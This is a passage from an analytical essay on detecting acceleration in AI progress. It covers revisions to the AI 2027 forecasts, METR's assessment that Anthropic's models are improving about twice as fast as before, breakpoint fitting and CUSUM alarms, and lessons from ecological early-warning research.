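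The project's comparison with *AI 2027* also shows how much depends on the choice of measure. In August it combined many measures and judged that events were moving at about 70–90% of the scenario's speed. In November it used a single measure and calculated that the speed-up from AI, or uplift, was five months ahead of the scenario. A critic at Second Thoughts had already complained that an earlier overall figure of 65% relied on measures such as benchmark scores and data centres, while uplift was at only 17% of its predicted level. The project replied that AI revenue had since overtaken the scenario. Either uplift grew extremely quickly in 2026 or at least one of these estimates was badly wrong.

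Some critics thought the team had updated too late. The AI commentator Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, argued that Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this acceleration for months, and that people shocked by METR's report were correcting an earlier failure to update. He was surprised that a few points on a graph of Anthropic's own capability index could change anyone's views so much. But he worried about overreaction too, and put the probability of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

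His first criticism fits the record of revisions. In April, August and November, Kokotajlo and Lifland both revised their forecasts to earlier dates. Three revisions are too few to prove that they were under-reacting, but the pattern resembles the earlier example of an analyst whose model can't represent a speed-up.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, first endorsed METR's findings and then became uncomfortable with how far people were taking them. METR studied the automation of AI research. People who expect slow progress often accept that AI research may soon be automated, but think a lack of data from other kinds of work will then hold AI back. METR's report has no bearing on that later step, so it shouldn't persuade them that AI will soon outperform experts in every field. This seems right, and it means the forecast for SAR has better support than the forecast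 for white-collar work.

Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments caused much of the acceleration. If AI caused half of it instead of 80%, the AI-driven speed-up would be about 1.45, and the team would have had to keep a different set of simulations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't easily determine how much AI contributed.

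Naam objects to the inputs more generally. Using data from the companies, he estimates that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons projected from capability scores are 33 and 41 times as long. A 33-fold error in the current horizon is about five doublings, which would delay a forecast based on time horizons by about 20 months at four months per doubling, but would not rule out rapid progress. His claim that the real-world horizon is also growing more slowly would matter more, because it would slow every later doubling.

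### How an analyst could repeat the exercise properly

The earlier vintages contained a strengthening signal. Between December and August, Kokotajlo's median for AC moved about two years earlier, at least partly because new AI systems did better than he had expected. But the medians gave little warning of what happened in November. A more useful series would have tracked the probability of one fixed event, such as AI speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times by November 2026. If that probability had gone from 1% to 2% to 4%, the outcome would still have been a surprise, but readers would have seen it becoming more likely.

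A reader asked the project whether anyone could test its model before 2031 or the arrival of AC. Intermediate events like this also make such tests possible, and the August model failed one within three months.

An analyst could separate the effect of new evidence from the effect of repairs to the model by running the inputs from every vintage through every version of the model. With four vintages and four versions, that takes 16 runs. Comparing runs of the same version shows the effect of the inputs, and comparing runs with the same inputs shows the effect of the changes to the model. The versions don't all need the same inputs, so the analyst would have to fill in some missing inputs. She would also have to sort the input changes into observations and judgements. If new observations alone move the arrival date earlier in every version, the signal has probably strengthened.

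### Older models with new data

An earlier AI forecasting model comes close to this kind of test. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra forecast transformative AI by estimating how much computing power it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain. In 2023 Tom Davidson published an updated version in which AI helps with AI research. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, this change to the model moved the median forecast ten years earlier, from 2053 to 2043.

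The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that when other people later put newer data into Davidson's model, its median moved to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Computing power and algorithms had both improved faster than he expected. This second shift is much better evidence of a strengthening signal, because the equations stayed the same and the inputs changed in response to observations, though it doesn't show that the equations were right.

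World3, a computer model of the world economy and environment, has a much longer history. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book by Donella Meadows and colleagues, made it famous. The model links population, industry, food, pollution and natural resources. In its standard run, industrial output and population grow beyond what the planet can support, then decline during the twenty-first century.

In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel and colleagues (2023) adjusted a later version of World3 to fit data from the decades since. The recalibrated model still showed overshoot and collapse, but most of the peaks were higher and came a few years later.

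The recalibration changed the model's numbers but kept its equations, which tend to produce overshoot unless the user adds major changes in policy or technology. The collapse in the new run is therefore partly a result of how the model works, so finding it again after fifty years is weaker confirmation than it sounds. The recalibration shows that a version of the model that collapses can fit fifty years of data, but it doesn't show that the signal has strengthened, since the peaks moved later.

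The data also can't yet distinguish well between World3's possible futures. *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) compared four World3 scenarios with real-world data, and two fitted best. In one, pollution causes a collapse, and in the other, new technology prevents most of the damage. They look similar for decades and diverge only around the turning point. AI forecasters face the same difficulty, because a brief acceleration and a lasting one can produce almost the same measurements for the first year.

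## Testing whether AI progress has changed pace

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts in November 2026 because METR had concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. To test a claim like this, an analyst plots capability scores against time and checks whether a line that bends at some date fits them better than a straight one. However, a few unusual models near the end of a series can make the bent line fit better even when the underlying pace has not changed.

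### Fitting two slopes

The line with a bend has this formula:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T)

Here t is the date in years, and T is the breakpoint, the date at which the line may change its slope. The last term is zero before T, so the score rises by b points a year. After T it rises by b + c points a year. The slope ratio compares the two rates:

slope ratio = (b + c) / b

If a score rose by 10 points a year before the breakpoint and 18 points a year after it, the slope ratio is 1.8, also called an 80% acceleration. For a quantity that grows by doubling, such as METR's time horizon, the analyst fits the lines to its logarithm. The slope ratio is then the old doubling time divided by the new one.

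A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, because setting c to zero makes it straight. A better fit is therefore evidence of a change only if the improvement is larger than chance would produce. Large improvements by chance are more likely when the analyst doesn't know the breakpoint in advance and tries every possible date to find the best fit, because even scores scattered around a straight trend will seem to bend somewhere.

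To allow for this, she can generate 1,000 artificial sets of scores around a straight line, with as much scatter as the real ones, and search each set for its best breakpoint. If only 3 of the sets show as large an improvement in fit as the real scores, that is strong evidence against a straight line. If 200 do, the evidence for a bend is weak. She can also hide some of the real scores, fit the straight and bent lines to the rest, and see which line predicts the hidden scores better.

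The ratio of the recent slope to the earlier one needs an interval that reflects uncertainty in both, since the earlier slope matters as much as the recent one. If the earlier rate is 15 points a year and the recent rate is 30, each with a standard error of 10%, the ratio is 2 and its 95% interval runs from about 1.4 to 2.6. If the earlier rate was really 20, the ratio falls to 1.5, even though the recent rate is unchanged. The interval also leaves out uncertainty about the breakpoint, the choice of models and the scale, unless the analyst varies those too.

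The scale is a particular problem for an index such as the ECI. As with IQ scores, the spacing between ECI scores depends on assumptions about how to combine the tests. If three models released a year apart score 100, 110 and 120, progress is steady. Another reasonable scale might keep the models in the same order but score them 100, 108 and 120, which would make the slope ratio 1.5.

### How one jump can look like faster progress

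Suppose a company's models improve by 15 points a year, and an analyst scores one model each quarter. In the third quarter the company makes a one-off gain of 8 points, perhaps by training a much larger model, and then returns to the old rate.

| Quarter | Without the jump | With the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 103.75 | 103.75 |
| 3 | 107.5 | 115.5 |
| 4 | 111.25 | 119.25 |
| 5 | 115 | 123 |

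The best-fitting straight line through a set of scores has this slope:

slope = Σ (t − mean t) × score / Σ (t − mean t)²

The five dates lie −0.5, −0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.5 years from the middle one, so the denominator of the slope formula is 0.625. The jump adds 8 points to each of the last three scores, which adds 8 × (0 + 0.25 + 0.5) = 6 to the numerator and 6 / 0.625 = 9.6 points a year to the slope. The fitted rate is therefore 24.6 points a year, 1.64 times the true rate of 15.

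The jump would not show up as a poor fit, because the fitted line misses the five scores by at most 3.2 points, and a single ECI score can easily be wrong by that much. For example, Epoch AI gives o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, a score of 136.6, with a 90% interval from 133.0 to 138.0.

More data would help distinguish a real acceleration from a jump. If the company continues at 15 points a year, the ratio falls to 1.25 after nine quarterly scores and to 1.13 after thirteen, whereas a real acceleration would keep it high. The fitted line also predicts higher scores than the jump explanation does, about 131 versus 127 for the sixth quarter, and the difference grows to 11 points a year after the fifth score.

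A jump of 8 points still matters because it equals more than six months of progress at the old rate, so every later milestone arrives that much earlier. But mistaking the jump for a faster pace leads to a much larger forecasting error. A milestone 60 points away takes four years to reach at 15 points a year, but less than two and a half years at 24.6 points a year.

### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI found that the highest ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, an acceleration of roughly 90%. METR's time horizons accelerated by 40% in October 2024, which Epoch AI regards as consistent with its own result. Both changes came at about the time companies introduced reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning.

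The 90% acceleration estimate depends partly on weak data. Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 for this analysis and warns that scores from before 2023, which help determine the earlier slope, are highly uncertain. If the true rate before April 2024 was 10 points a year instead of 8, the acceleration was only 50%.

The agreement with METR's horizons gives some support, but both measures could exaggerate the effect of the same change in training. Both rely heavily on tasks that software can grade, and reinforcement learning works particularly well on such tasks.

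Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test. It fitted several curves to each of four capability measures, including a straight line and a hyperbola, which keeps getting steeper, and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the researchers attributed to reasoning models. These models brought both a one-off jump and a steeper trend, so an analyst who allowed for only one would have misjudged the other.

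In later data, Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning have improved by 6 points a year. The ratio of these rates, 2.3, compares two kinds of model instead of two periods, so it doesn't mean the acceleration has grown. The straight line matters more, because it means the best scores kept their faster pace without speeding up again.

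Cybersecurity may be an exception. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, first estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. It later shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and then found newer models above both trends. If the institute measured both doubling times the same way, the slope ratio is 1.7. Over a year, tasks would get 5.9 times as long at the faster rate and 2.8 times as long at the slower one. Progress may have sped up again, but a single jump would also put the newer models above both trends.

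### Anthropic's own estimates

An analyst can read Anthropic's 2026 statements about its pace, and about its twofold threshold, as successive vintages of one estimate.

The earliest test was not very convincing. Anthropic's February risk report relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size and wording, and because people struggle to answer such questions accurately. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the research itself.

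Anthropic later reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, noted that this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. But in every economic model he tried, a researcher's output more than doubled, assuming each line was as good and as concise as code from before 2025. Others at METR disagreed. The assumption about the code is questionable, because if AI uses twice as many lines to do the same job, the eightfold rise is really a fourfold one.

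Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

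METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The criticism of the public wording seems fair. An estimate of 1.97 with a wide margin of error can't show whether the true value is above or below two, and most readers of "not yet" would have imagined a larger gap.

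More figures came in the system cards, the technical documents that Anthropic publishes with its models. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports estimates of at least 1.5 times in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR then estimated 1.9 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because METR included new models that Anthropic had not released.

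In the sequence 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9, the first step may not be a real increase, because "at least 1.5" is a lower limit and the true estimate could already have been 1.7. The step from 1.7 to 1.9 is better evidence of a strengthening signal. If the two estimates otherwise used the same data and method, the added models must have scored above the trend fitted without them, since models exactly on that trend would have left the ratio unchanged.

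Even so, not all of that step is recent progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR studied three recent unreleased models, called Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August–September and September–October. Outsiders learned about the first model about four months after its training ended, so published estimates can rise months after the progress behind them.

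### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

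METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that the company made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as it had between October 2023 and October 2025.

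In its more cautious overall judgement, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. This judgement covers only well-specified tasks. Most of the METR staff on the project came to share it, though substantial disagreement remained, according to uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

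The estimate also depends on how METR does the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analysis choices. The low end is close to no acceleration and well below the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so quoting only that interval makes the result look more certain than it is.

Zvi notes that the METR team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, the safety researcher who commented on the adversarial collaboration, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This makes it less likely that wishful analysis explains the result, although the index could still be faulty.

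### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR estimates that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but describes this figure as very uncertain. It is confident that computing power for training did not start growing faster, which removes one of the main alternative explanations. Interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress. Employees said AI mostly helps people do research and rarely does it alone, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon contribute more.

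The employees' own estimates are much higher. The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls, those who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because individual gains don't add up to the same gain for the company. If the staff really are 12 times as productive and progress has only doubled, something other than their work must be holding it back, but it seems at least as likely that they are exaggerating.

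METR also thinks that other causes probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025. AI may therefore account for most of the extra speed today without having caused the initial acceleration. An analyst who sees a breakpoint in October 2025 should not assume that AI became useful for research then.

The 80% figure doesn't settle whether Anthropic has reached a twofold acceleration, because acceleration can be measured against the past pace, as a slope ratio does, or against the pace without AI, as Anthropic did in its August report. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then other causes alone would have raised the pace to about 1.18 times the old one. Research would then be about 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI (1.9 / 1.18).

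Without AI, however, progress might have slowed, since research tends to get harder. If the pace would have dropped to 0.8 of its old level, AI now makes research about 2.4 times as fast. Nobody can observe the pace without AI, so the same AECI scores are compatible with a speedup above or below the threshold.

Even if the threshold refers only to the slope ratio, the measurement is too uncertain to show whether Anthropic has crossed it. Treating METR's confidence interval as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the ratio exceeds two. According to Zvi, however, Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company appeared to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

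### Whether the earlier pace was unusually slow

When METR includes models from all developers, the slope ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. One is that the scores of Anthropic's older models were too low. If Anthropic's true rate before October 2025 was a third higher than measured, that alone would bring the ratio down to 1.4. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case its scores may be the better guide to real ability.

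Another possibility is that Anthropic was catching up. Suppose the best models improve by 14 points a year, and a company that has kept pace 7 points behind them draws level within a year. Its models gain 21 points in that year, a slope ratio of 1.5, even though the industry's best score is still rising at the same rate. This would fit the straight line that Epoch AI found in the highest ECI scores since September 2024. If so, the company could not sustain its faster rate after reaching the front unless something else changed.

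The two indexes may also measure different skills. Todd's best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's index contains more coding tasks and tasks for AI agents. Progress in mathematics has more influence on the upper end of Epoch AI's index. Todd would pay more attention to Anthropic's index because coding skill matters more for AI that speeds up AI research. That is reasonable for that one risk, but an acceleration in Anthropic's index may not extend to other abilities.

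METR lists reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration, including the slow early period, causes other than AI, and the index's focus on tasks that are easy to check. METR also lists reasons it may have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, automating more research tasks could speed up progress again, and growth in AECI has sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects.

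The focus on easily checked tasks is close to an objection Ramez Naam raised before METR's report, that benchmarks exaggerate how well AI does real work. But a constant exaggeration can't produce a slope ratio above 1. If benchmarks always make progress look twice as fast as it is, both slopes double and the ratio stays the same. Naam's objection explains the acceleration only if the exaggeration has grown since October 2025, for instance because companies have trained their models more heavily on tasks that software can check. His comparison with real work at OpenAI is some evidence that it has grown, but it covers a different company and only a few months.

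### One jump or several

Zvi acknowledges that the public models alone could fit the single-jump explanation, with a step up at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. The step could have had a one-time cause, such as a move to a larger model size. If so, the slope ratio would fall over the following year, as in the example with five quarterly scores.

Zvi thinks the unreleased models rule out a single jump, because they continue the steeper line beyond Mythos. They are the right evidence, since after a single jump, later models should be above the old trend but improve at the old rate. If Models 2, 3 and 4 each gained more than the old rate would allow, the company has either moved to a faster trend or made several jumps in a row, which are mostly two ways of describing the same thing.

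Still, Anthropic finished training all three models within about four months. Over that time, the old trend of 15 points a year would give a gain of about 5 points, and a pace 1.9 times as fast would give about 9.5. The difference of 4.5 points is not much larger than the error in a single score. The older trend rests on many more months of data, so an analyst should expect the next few models to change the estimate considerably.

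The way analysts date the models could also create a false acceleration. A company usually finishes training a model some time before it releases it. If an analyst dates older models by their release and unreleased ones by the end of training, the new models appear too early on the graph. At 15 points a year, a three-month lag adds almost 4 points, about half the jump in the earlier example. It is safest to use the same kind of date for every model. Including older unreleased models also helps, and METR's data contained one from 2022.

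Outsiders can't test Models 2, 3 and 4, so for now they have to rely on the company's internal scores. This is a serious drawback for anyone tracking the signal from public information, because the straight line in Epoch AI's index and the bend in Anthropic's could both be correct if the newest models are missing from the public series.

### The redactions and Anthropic's reply

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and disclose whether they depended on the missing evidence. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. It also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even readers with full access might have reached different conclusions.

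The redactions weaken some conclusions more than others. The published report centres on the AECI scores, including those of the unreleased models, so outsiders can examine the bend in the trend, but they have much less evidence about what caused it or how the trend will continue. METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. METR also changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times as it received more information, and it is not confident in its current view.

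Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied on the day of publication. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could help others go faster, which would make the risks worse.

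That concern is legitimate, but it applies more to the methods behind the speed-up than to its size. Anthropic could publish a dated AECI score for every model, including the unreleased ones, and its estimate of how fast it would progress without AI, while revealing little about how to copy the speed-up. The company also had a commercial interest in how people saw its progress, because it planned to sell shares to the public later that month, as KSL reports. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish an analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against its scaling policy. A forecast of the next few models' scores would be the most useful thing to include, and outsiders could compare those scores with both a single jump and a lasting acceleration.

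## Deciding when a signal justifies an alarm

METR estimated that Anthropic's acceleration was close to the company's own threshold, with a margin of error that covered both sides of it. Many warnings will be similarly ambiguous. Analysts who wait for certainty lose the lead time that made the signal worth finding. But if they raise the alarm at every faint sign, most of their alarms will be false, which can happen even with a good detector.

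### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a team examines 1,000 odd results from tests of AI systems, and 10 of them are early signs of a dangerous ability. The team's detector flags 80% of the real signs and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| | Real signs | Harmless results | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 891 | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 8 of the 107 alarms (7.5%) are real. There are 99 harmless results for every real sign, so even a modest error rate among them produces far more false alarms than correct ones. Catching all 10 real signs would raise the share of correct alarms only to 9%. Reducing the share of harmless results wrongly flagged from 10% to 1% would raise it to 45%, so the team should work first on ruling out harmless explanations.

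People easily confuse the chance that a real sign sets off the alarm (80%) with the chance that an alarm is real (7.5%), a mistake known in court as the prosecutor's fallacy. *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values* describes the same problem in ordinary research. In one of its examples, a positive result has a 26% chance of being false if the hypothesis had a 50% chance of being true beforehand, and a 76% chance of being false if the hypothesis started at 10%.

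Nobody knows the base rate for AI warning signs. With the same detector, about a third of alarms would be correct if 60 of the 1,000 results were real signs, and less than 1% if only one was.

### Checking the same quantity repeatedly

Suppose an analyst tests one quantity every quarter for five years, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, she has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of at least one false alarm, the same as if she had checked twenty different quantities once each. Readers have a harder time noticing repetition over time, because each quarterly report contains only one test.

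She could make every test stricter. If each has a 0.25% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one over five years falls to about 5%, but she will miss more real changes. If a change raises the reading by 2.5 times its typical random error, the original test would catch it 80% of the time in any one quarter, and the stricter test only 38%.

Both tests are also applied to each reading separately, so five slightly high readings in a row count for no more than one, even though they are stronger evidence.

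### Adding up small surprises

The statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy in 1954, the cumulative-sum method, or CUSUM. The analyst keeps a running total, S:

S = max(0, previous S + surprise − k)

The surprise is the observed value minus the forecast, divided by the typical forecast error. Each time, the analyst subtracts a constant, k, from the surprise and adds the result to a running total, S. Subtracting k keeps ordinary noise from building up. S can't fall below zero, so low readings from years ago can't cancel out a rise today. The analyst raises the alarm when S exceeds a chosen level, h.

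Here are five readings with k set at 0.5:

| Reading | Surprise | Calculation | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 + 0.2 − 0.5, which is below zero | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0 + 0.9 − 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.4 + 1.1 − 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.0 + 0.8 − 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 + 1.6 − 0.5 | 2.4 |

None of the five readings is extreme on its own. The largest, 1.6, is just below the 1.64 that a 5% test for unusually high values would require. But four of the five are well above what she expected, and S reaches 2.4 at the fifth reading. She then raises the alarm if h is 2, but keeps waiting if h is 4.

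Analysts usually set k at half the size of the change they want to detect, so 0.5 suits a lasting rise of 1 in the average surprise. Raising h reduces false alarms but delays detection. The next table gives approximate averages for quarterly readings, assuming that the surprises are independent and follow a bell curve.

| h | Time to a false alarm if nothing changes | Time to detect a lasting rise of 1 |
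|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 years | 13 months |
| 3 | 29 years | 19 months |
| 4 | 84 years | 25 months |
| 5 | 233 years | 31 months |

Raising the alarm threshold h by one point cuts the false alarm rate to about a third and delays detection by another six months. To match the false alarm rate at h = 4, a test of single readings would have to be so strict that it would take more than six years, on average, to detect the same rise. The single-reading test does about as well only when the change is a large, sudden jump.

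A delay of 25 months may be tolerable in a factory, but an AI time horizon that doubles every four months grows about 76-fold in that time. An analyst of AI progress would probably have to set a low h and accept more false alarms, or find a way to take readings more often.

### Why a few AI models a year are not enough

Leading companies release only a few major models a year, which makes the method hard to calibrate. An estimate of the typical forecast error based on eight past models could easily be wrong by a quarter. If the true error is 25% larger than the analyst assumed, the average wait for a false alarm at h = 4 drops from about 336 readings to about 90. Treating ten benchmark scores from one model as ten readings doesn't solve this, because whatever made the model unusual probably affected all ten.

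Biased forecasts can also set off an alarm when the pace of progress hasn't changed. Many forecasters have underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. If scores exceed forecasts by an average surprise of 0.3, the wait for an alarm falls to about 60 readings. The alarm would correctly show that the forecasts were too low, but the analyst might wrongly report that AI progress had sped up.

An alarm should also outperform a fixed review schedule. Katz (2026), in *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?*, studied when to replace a forecasting model, using 47,982 monthly data series. A simple tracking signal, which prompts a search for a new model when recent errors lean in one direction, did no better than a fixed schedule with the same number of searches. A more elaborate detector beat its matching schedule when Katz combined it with a cautious way of choosing the new model, but there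 was little accuracy to gain. An AI safety team could make the same comparison by checking whether its alarms find more than the same number of reviews on fixed dates.

### Rising variance before a collapse

CUSUM needs a forecast to compare with each reading. Some ecologists and climate scientists hoped to find warning signs that didn't require a forecast. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) argued that very different systems show similar statistical changes as they approach a tipping point, where a small push can cause an abrupt shift.

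The theory starts from how a system recovers. A healthy lake returns to normal soon after a storm, but one close to turning permanently murky recovers slowly. Its state each month therefore resembles the previous month's more closely, which statisticians measure as rising autocorrelation. The effects of successive storms also overlap, so the variance rises. In the simplest model,

next deviation = a × present deviation + random shock

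variance = (variance of the shocks) / (1 − a²)

Here a is the share of a disturbance that remains after one time step. If half remains after a month, the lake's variance is 1.3 times that of the shocks. If 90% remains, the lake's variance is 5.3 times that of the shocks, which is about four times as high as before even though the shocks are no larger.

Early results were encouraging. One analysis found rising autocorrelation before all eight of the abrupt climate changes it examined, and variance in brain activity can rise minutes before an epileptic seizure. But Scheffer and his colleagues also listed ways the method could fail. A sudden outside shock can tip a system without any gradual change beforehand, a change in the weather can raise the variance of a lake that is in no danger, and the results depend on how the analyst filters the data.

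The theory doesn't apply to AI capability scores, which climb steadily and have no resting point to return to. It is still relevant here because other researchers later tested a promising warning method in detail, and AI warning methods have had no comparable testing.

### How often the statistics fail

All eight climate records ended in an abrupt change. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, objected that researchers who mainly study systems known to have collapsed learn little about false alarms. They also criticised the usual significance test for trends in variance or autocorrelation. Analysts calculate these statistics in overlapping windows, so neighbouring values share most of their data, and with enough data the test will find a "significant" trend in almost any system.

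To measure the error rates, they fitted a model of a stable system and a model of a system nearing collapse to each of three data sets. They simulated 500 series from each model and checked how well rising variance distinguished the two groups of series. They compared this with a likelihood method, which picks the model that makes the data more probable.

| Data set | Collapses caught by rising variance | Collapses caught by likelihood method |
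|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory | 5% | 34% |
| Ice-core record of a glaciation | 5% | 100% |

These figures are for a threshold that gives false alarms in 5% of stable systems. For the last two data sets, rising variance triggered alarms equally often in collapsing and stable systems, a likelihood ratio of about 1, so an alarm did not help tell them apart. Using variance to catch 90% of collapses in the water flea data would have meant false alarms in 81% of stable systems. The test favored both methods because every simulated collapse followed the theory.

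Real ecosystems gave similar results. *Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems* (Gsell, Scharfenberger and colleagues, 2016) applied four indicators to 16 data series from five well-studied lakes, all of which had changed abruptly. The indicators failed in 44% of the 64 cases. At least one gave a warning in 14 of the 16 series, sometimes years ahead. This is less impressive than it sounds, because if each indicator had been a coin toss, at least one of the four would be expected to come up heads in 15 of the 16.

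Burthe, Henrys and colleagues (2016), in *Do early warning indicators consistently predict nonlinear change in long-term ecological data?*, used 126 series from British lakes and the North Sea, including many without a known collapse. Their counts imply that about 15% of the warnings from rising variance came with a turning point in the species' numbers, and about 20% of the turning points came with a warning. For autocorrelation, the figures were 21% and 24%. The test was partly unfair to the theory because not all of these turning points were tipping points, but a lake manager would want a warning of either.

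*Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) addressed that objection by first sorting the changes in nine lakes into types. Few were true tipping points. The best method, which combined several species, classified yearly data correctly about 71% of the time (plausible range 47% to 87%), compared with 29% for the traditional method.

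Theoretical work shows that early warning signals can both miss collapses and raise false alarms. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos, 2013) showed that even fairly simple model ecosystems can collapse without triggering the usual indicators. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identified classes of system that always show the signals but never collapse.

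"We no longer speak of early warning signals but of indicators of resilience," Scheffer told the Dutch university magazine Resource (2017). He thought researchers could measure whether a system was losing resilience but could never predict the shift, because it depends partly on chance.

### Alarms that depend on the analyst's settings

Before calculating any of these indicators, the analyst must choose a window length and a way to remove trends and seasonal patterns. In *Probabilistic Multivariate Early Warning Signals*, Laitinen and Lahti (2022) used a window half as long as the series, which they describe as a common default, and chose the amount of smoothing by eye. They proposed a new method partly to reduce such manual choices.

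Whether a system raises an alarm can depend more on its settings than on the data. O'Brien and colleagues tested a machine learning model trained to recognise approaching tipping points. With one way of scaling the monthly data, the model nearly always raised the alarm, catching 92% of the real transitions but correctly clearing only 20% of the series without one. With another, it seldom raised the alarm, catching 12% of the transitions and clearing 77% of the other series.

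The same thing happens outside ecology. In *Sensitivity and Early Detection of Bayesian Causal Impact Models for Marketing Interventions*, Pellegrini (2026) simulated an alarm for falling message traffic at a travel company. With no fall added, a seven-day check with a narrow prediction interval raised the alarm every time, while a ten-day check with a wide interval never did.

An analyst can guard against this by fixing the settings before the data arrive and reporting how often the alarm would have gone off under other reasonable settings. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) recommends systematic sensitivity analysis for this reason. It also recommends treating the indicators as rough evidence about a system's changing resilience, within a broader monitoring programme.

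### When an uncertain alarm is worth acting on

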